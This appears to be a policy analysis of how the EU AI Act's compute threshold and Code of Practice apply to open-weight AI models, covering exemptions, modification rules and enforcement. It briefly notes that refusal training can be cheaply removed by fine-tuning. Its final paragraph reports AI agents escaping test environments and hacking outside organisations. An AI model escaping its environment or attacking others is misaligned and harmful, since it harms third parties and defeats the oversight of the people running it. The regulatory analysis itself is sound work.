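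Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a modest increase in the threshold could free it from the extra duties for both.

If the threshold were raised tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain of the 25 models on the mid-2025 list for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate. Neither is open-weight. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, but also Anthropic's Claude 2 from 2023, which scores only 120 on Epoch's index. No single compute threshold separates strong models from weak ones, because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling.

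This is why critics call the measure too blunt. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025), a think tank, criticises the Act for relying on one-dimensional numerical thresholds, which it says depart from the Act's original, technologically neutral design. Pistillo and Villalobos examine how developers can gain capability without adding much training compute.

- Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving from distillation and related forms of model reuse at up to about ten times.
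- In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training, which they estimate saves 20–76%. The makers of Falcon 3 10B, a small open-weight model, did this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, enlarging it, and adding 2 trillion more. That took about a quarter less compute than training the larger model on all 16 trillion.
- A developer can let the model compute for longer when it answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount typically allows about 100 times less training compute for the same performance.

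Meta used distillation to train Llama 4 Maverick, with Behemoth, whose estimated compute is five times the threshold, as the teacher. Maverick itself used less than a quarter of the threshold. Meta released Maverick's weights but not Behemoth's. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for the compute saved when they apply the threshold to reused models. With the full tenfold adjustment, Maverick would count as 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold.

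Their account of the problem is more convincing than this solution. They acknowledge that the estimated savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them, so the multiplier would be uncertain. That would undermine the main advantage of using compute, which is that developers and regulators can agree on the number.

The Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This power could plainly apply to Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3, since both are general-purpose language models. But the Commission must first notice a model and decide to act, and the weights may have spread widely by then.

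The Act also has a gap for specialised models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3, a protein-design model with a freely downloadable version, could make some steps in developing a biological weapon easier. The Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its Guidelines associate generality with human language, which ESM3 does not use.

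Qureshi and colleagues also say that the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the 10^23 rule of thumb for general-purpose models. This looks like a mistake, because the downloadable version has 1.4 billion parameters and, with the 771 billion tokens they cite, the usual formula gives only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which is not public. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the downloadable model falls outside the rules, but weakens the case that it resembles the models the Act was written for.

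### The Commission's review of the threshold

By July 2025 the Commission was planning to update the threshold. It wanted to use its own power to amend the figure and keep the change separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. Bertuzzi reported that it would brief the member states on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

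In October 2025 the JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house research centre, announced six expert reports on classifying general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cited an internal note and listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

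There is no sign that it has changed the figure since. The text of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25 in September 2026. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and Uuk (2026) does not list the threshold among the meeting's topics in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The most demanding duties currently depend on developers' own declarations, and the same newsletter describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, including their compute figures.

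Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models the Commission regards as posing systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires a published list of these models, but no publication has been confirmed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a model enters the class but names none. The Commission says that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been receiving information from the developers of the most advanced ones since 2025. Unless the Commission publishes the list, outsiders have to rely on estimates such as Epoch's, which cannot show which developers have notified the Commission or successfully contested the classification.

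## What the classification requires of developers who publish weights

An open-weight developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP loses the AI Act's open-source exemptions and must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Much of this work is useful only before release, because afterwards the developer no longer controls the copies. Meta and NVIDIA seem to have until 2 August 2027 to bring their 2024 models into compliance. No enforcement action over an open-weight model has become public.

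### The open-source exemption

Below the threshold, a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip three obligations, which the European Commission lists in its FAQ:

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities, including details of the architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use
- giving documentation to companies that build the model into their own products
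- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

The reasoning is that published weights and architecture already make a model fairly transparent. They reveal little about the training data, though, so every developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the data it used. Above the threshold, all of these obligations apply regardless of the licence.

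Llama 3.1's licence fails the Act's test for a free and open-source licence. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, and the European Commission gives user caps as an example of a disqualifying restriction. The cap disqualifies the licence even though only a handful of companies are that large.

Mistral Large 2 more clearly fails to qualify for the exemption. Mistral allows only research and non-commercial use, and businesses need a separate commercial licence. The Commission counts free academic use combined with paid commercial use as monetisation, which would be enough to rule out the exemption.

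NVIDIA's licence for Nemotron-4 340B probably qualifies, because it allows commercial use, modification and redistribution with no cap on the number of users. A licence can still qualify if it restricts dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

Of these three developers, only NVIDIA seems to lose an exemption by crossing the threshold. Meta and Mistral would have to provide the documentation at any level of compute. NVIDIA's loss looks small, since its technical report already covers much of the required information.

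### The extra duties once copies are out

Article 55 contains the duties specific to models with systemic risk, but gives little detail on how to meet them. Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. Several of its safety and security measures deal specifically with downloadable models.

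Evaluation changes least when the weights are published, because a developer can do all of it before release and outside testing becomes easier. The Code asks developers to give independent evaluators free access to the released model, and a public download is one accepted way to do that. But the developer's own tests need to be tougher, because they must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. Testing only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests would therefore reveal little about what an attacker could do with an open-weight model.

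Risk is harder to reduce once a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, block users and replace the model overnight, but none of these measures works on a copy on someone else's machine. The Code requires safeguards that suit the release strategy and are sufficiently robust against attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. It lists training a model to refuse requests as an example, but fine-tuning can undo this cheaply. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, because an attacker then has to teach the model something new. A developer can also offer restricted access first and publish the weights later, once it has seen how people use the model.

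Samwald and colleagues list the release strategy, and how easily people can remove a model's safeguards, among the possible sources of systemic risk. A model that is acceptable behind an interface may therefore be unacceptable as a download. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding, which can include holding the model back, restricting its licence, or withdrawing or recalling it. With open weights, only holding the model back is fully effective, because withdrawal removes only the official download, leaving existing copies in use, and people who intend harm will ignore a stricter licence.

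Incident reporting depends on the developer finding out that something has happened. Under the Code, the deadline for a first report runs from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

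A company that hosts its own model can search its logs for incidents, but an open-weight developer relies on other people's reports. The Code's suggested methods therefore include monitoring known malware, software repositories and public forums. Developers must also tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents to them. Even so, Meta would probably not hear of an attack by someone running Llama on private hardware unless investigators identified the model.

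The Code's cybersecurity requirements end when the developer publishes the weights, since there is no longer anything to steal. Before then, the developer must protect them against threats that include a team of about ten experienced attackers with several months and up to €1 million. This protection matters even when the developer plans to publish the weights, because after a theft it could no longer keep them private by cancelling the release.

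A model is also exempt from the Code's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Releasing a strong open-weight model therefore exempts weaker closed models.

The reporting deadline could be a problem for open releases. Developers must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim version justifying the release. This delay is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, but published weights can't be recalled, so the AI Office could receive the full evidence up to three weeks after an open release became irreversible.

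### Cost, feasibility and irreversible release

Developers who publish weights can object that the rules suit companies that sell access to their models. The Code calls for qualified testing teams, outside evaluators and senior staff responsible for risk. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate time to test for most risks. A developer that gives its model away has no usage fees to cover these costs, and it cannot monitor private copies well however much it spends. If the duties discourage companies from publishing large models, researchers and small firms lose models they could have inspected and adapted.

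The main reply is that a release needs more checking beforehand if nobody can reverse it. After publishing the weights, a developer can no longer fix most of the problems it finds, as it could with a hosted model.

A developer that crosses the threshold has already spent millions on compute, so a month of evaluation is unlikely to make the project unaffordable. A non-profit using donated chips would have a stronger case that it can't afford the testing. The Code of Practice lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

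The objection is stronger for monitoring after release. The Code requires only "appropriate" monitoring, so a developer that can't see how people use its model may be able to do less. How much less is unclear, so an open-weight developer that wants to comply can't easily tell when it has done enough.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model usually takes on none of these duties. It becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training on roughly 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, around one five-thousandth of the limit.

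Tülu 3 405B is a useful test of this rule because it substantially modifies an existing model. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released it in January 2025 after training Llama 3.1 405B further on example answers, human-style preferences and problems with checkable solutions. The first stage used about 940,000 examples. Even if each had 4,000 tokens and Ai2 went through them twice, that stage would have taken only 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. For reinforcement learning, Ai2 used 256 GPUs, which would need about 19 months at full rated speed to reach the threshold of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Ai2 released Tülu only six months after Meta released Llama, so the additional training was far below the threshold and Ai2 did not become a provider under this rule.

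The European Commission made the limit relative to the original model's compute to treat large and small models alike. Training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now.

The rule measures how much training someone did, which can be a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became. For example, removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Meta's risk assessment for Llama would therefore have to consider small fine-tunes that remove the model's safeguards, even though Meta cannot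 control who makes them.

If a company modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of a new model, the new model is also classified as having systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, but its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification.

A developer that modifies a model could also push it over the threshold, because the compute used to train the original weights counts towards the modified model's total. A company that trained Zhipu AI's GLM-5 on about 14 trillion more tokens would pass both the one-third limit and 10^25 FLOP. It would then seem to become the provider of a model with systemic risk, while Zhipu's original stayed below the threshold.

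The rule is harder to apply when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. If the modifier cannot estimate that compute, the limit becomes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Mistral Large 2, these limits correspond to training on about 4.5 trillion and 45 billion tokens. Without a public list of models with systemic risk, a company that wants to modify Mistral Large 2 may not know which limit applies. It could avoid the problem by relying on an outside estimate such as Epoch AI's, though that one is imprecise.

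### The 2027 deadline for older models

Developers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This covers Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2, all from mid-2024. The extension applies to developers' obligations under the Act generally, so it presumably includes notification. In that case, Meta and NVIDIA are not in breach if they haven't yet notified the Commission.

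Developers don't have to retrain old models or make them unlearn data if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Under the same conditions, they don't have to provide missing information about old training data, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

The amendments that took effect in July 2026 appear not to have changed this deadline. The postponements in the European Commission's press release from that month, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately. In August, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) still told companies to check which of their models benefit from the transition.

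Grok-2 is less straightforward because xAI launched it in August 2024 but published the weights only in August 2025. Under the Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU. Under the Guidelines, this includes access through an app, a website or a programming interface. If EU customers could use Grok-2 before 2 August 2025, xAI seems to have until 2027 to comply as well. This is awkward because publishing the weights changes the risk far more than most updates do, yet it doesn't change the deadline.

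An older model has a reasonable chance of avoiding the stricter class, because the Commission would compare it with the leading models at the time of notification. Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old by August 2027. NVIDIA may have an easier case than Meta because its Nemotron-4 exceeds the threshold by much less.

Developers of older models also have a reason to make this argument early. If the Commission accepted it before the deadline, the extra duties would end before they had to comply. NVIDIA would probably also regain the open-source exemptions, but Meta would still have to provide the ordinary documentation because of its licence.

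### Who signed the Code

In September 2026, Meta and NVIDIA, the two developers whose models are most clearly above the threshold, were not on the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the copyright and transparency rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which make some of the strongest open-weight models, were not on the list either.

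Meta publicly refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025).

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't change a developer's legal duties, but it makes compliance harder to demonstrate. The European Commission expects a non-signatory to explain how its own measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also ask for information and access to the model more often. A signatory can expect the Commission to focus on whether the company follows the Code, and the Commission may reduce a fine in recognition of commitments the company has carried out.

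### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

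A recall would work poorly on open weights. The Commission could make Meta take down its downloads and stop offering the model in the EU, but Meta could not delete the copies that other people hold. Fines don't depend on recovering those copies, so they may be the more effective threat for a large company, though they can punish a careless release only after it has happened.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Such requests come before any formal investigation.

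The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the developers that received the safety questions. She said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and how developers monitor a model's use after release. Meta and Mistral were among five companies that did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

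The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required data summary or had not answered informal enquiries. Earlier that month, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted about 20 missing summaries, excluding models with the 2027 deadline. Some open-weight developers probably received these questions, since many Asian developers publish their weights.

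The most serious case so far concerns other companies' conduct during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents had escaped from test environments. The answer could matter a great deal for open-weight models, because if the Commission has little power over a model before it reaches the market, it will struggle to intervene while a developer can still decide not to publish the weights.
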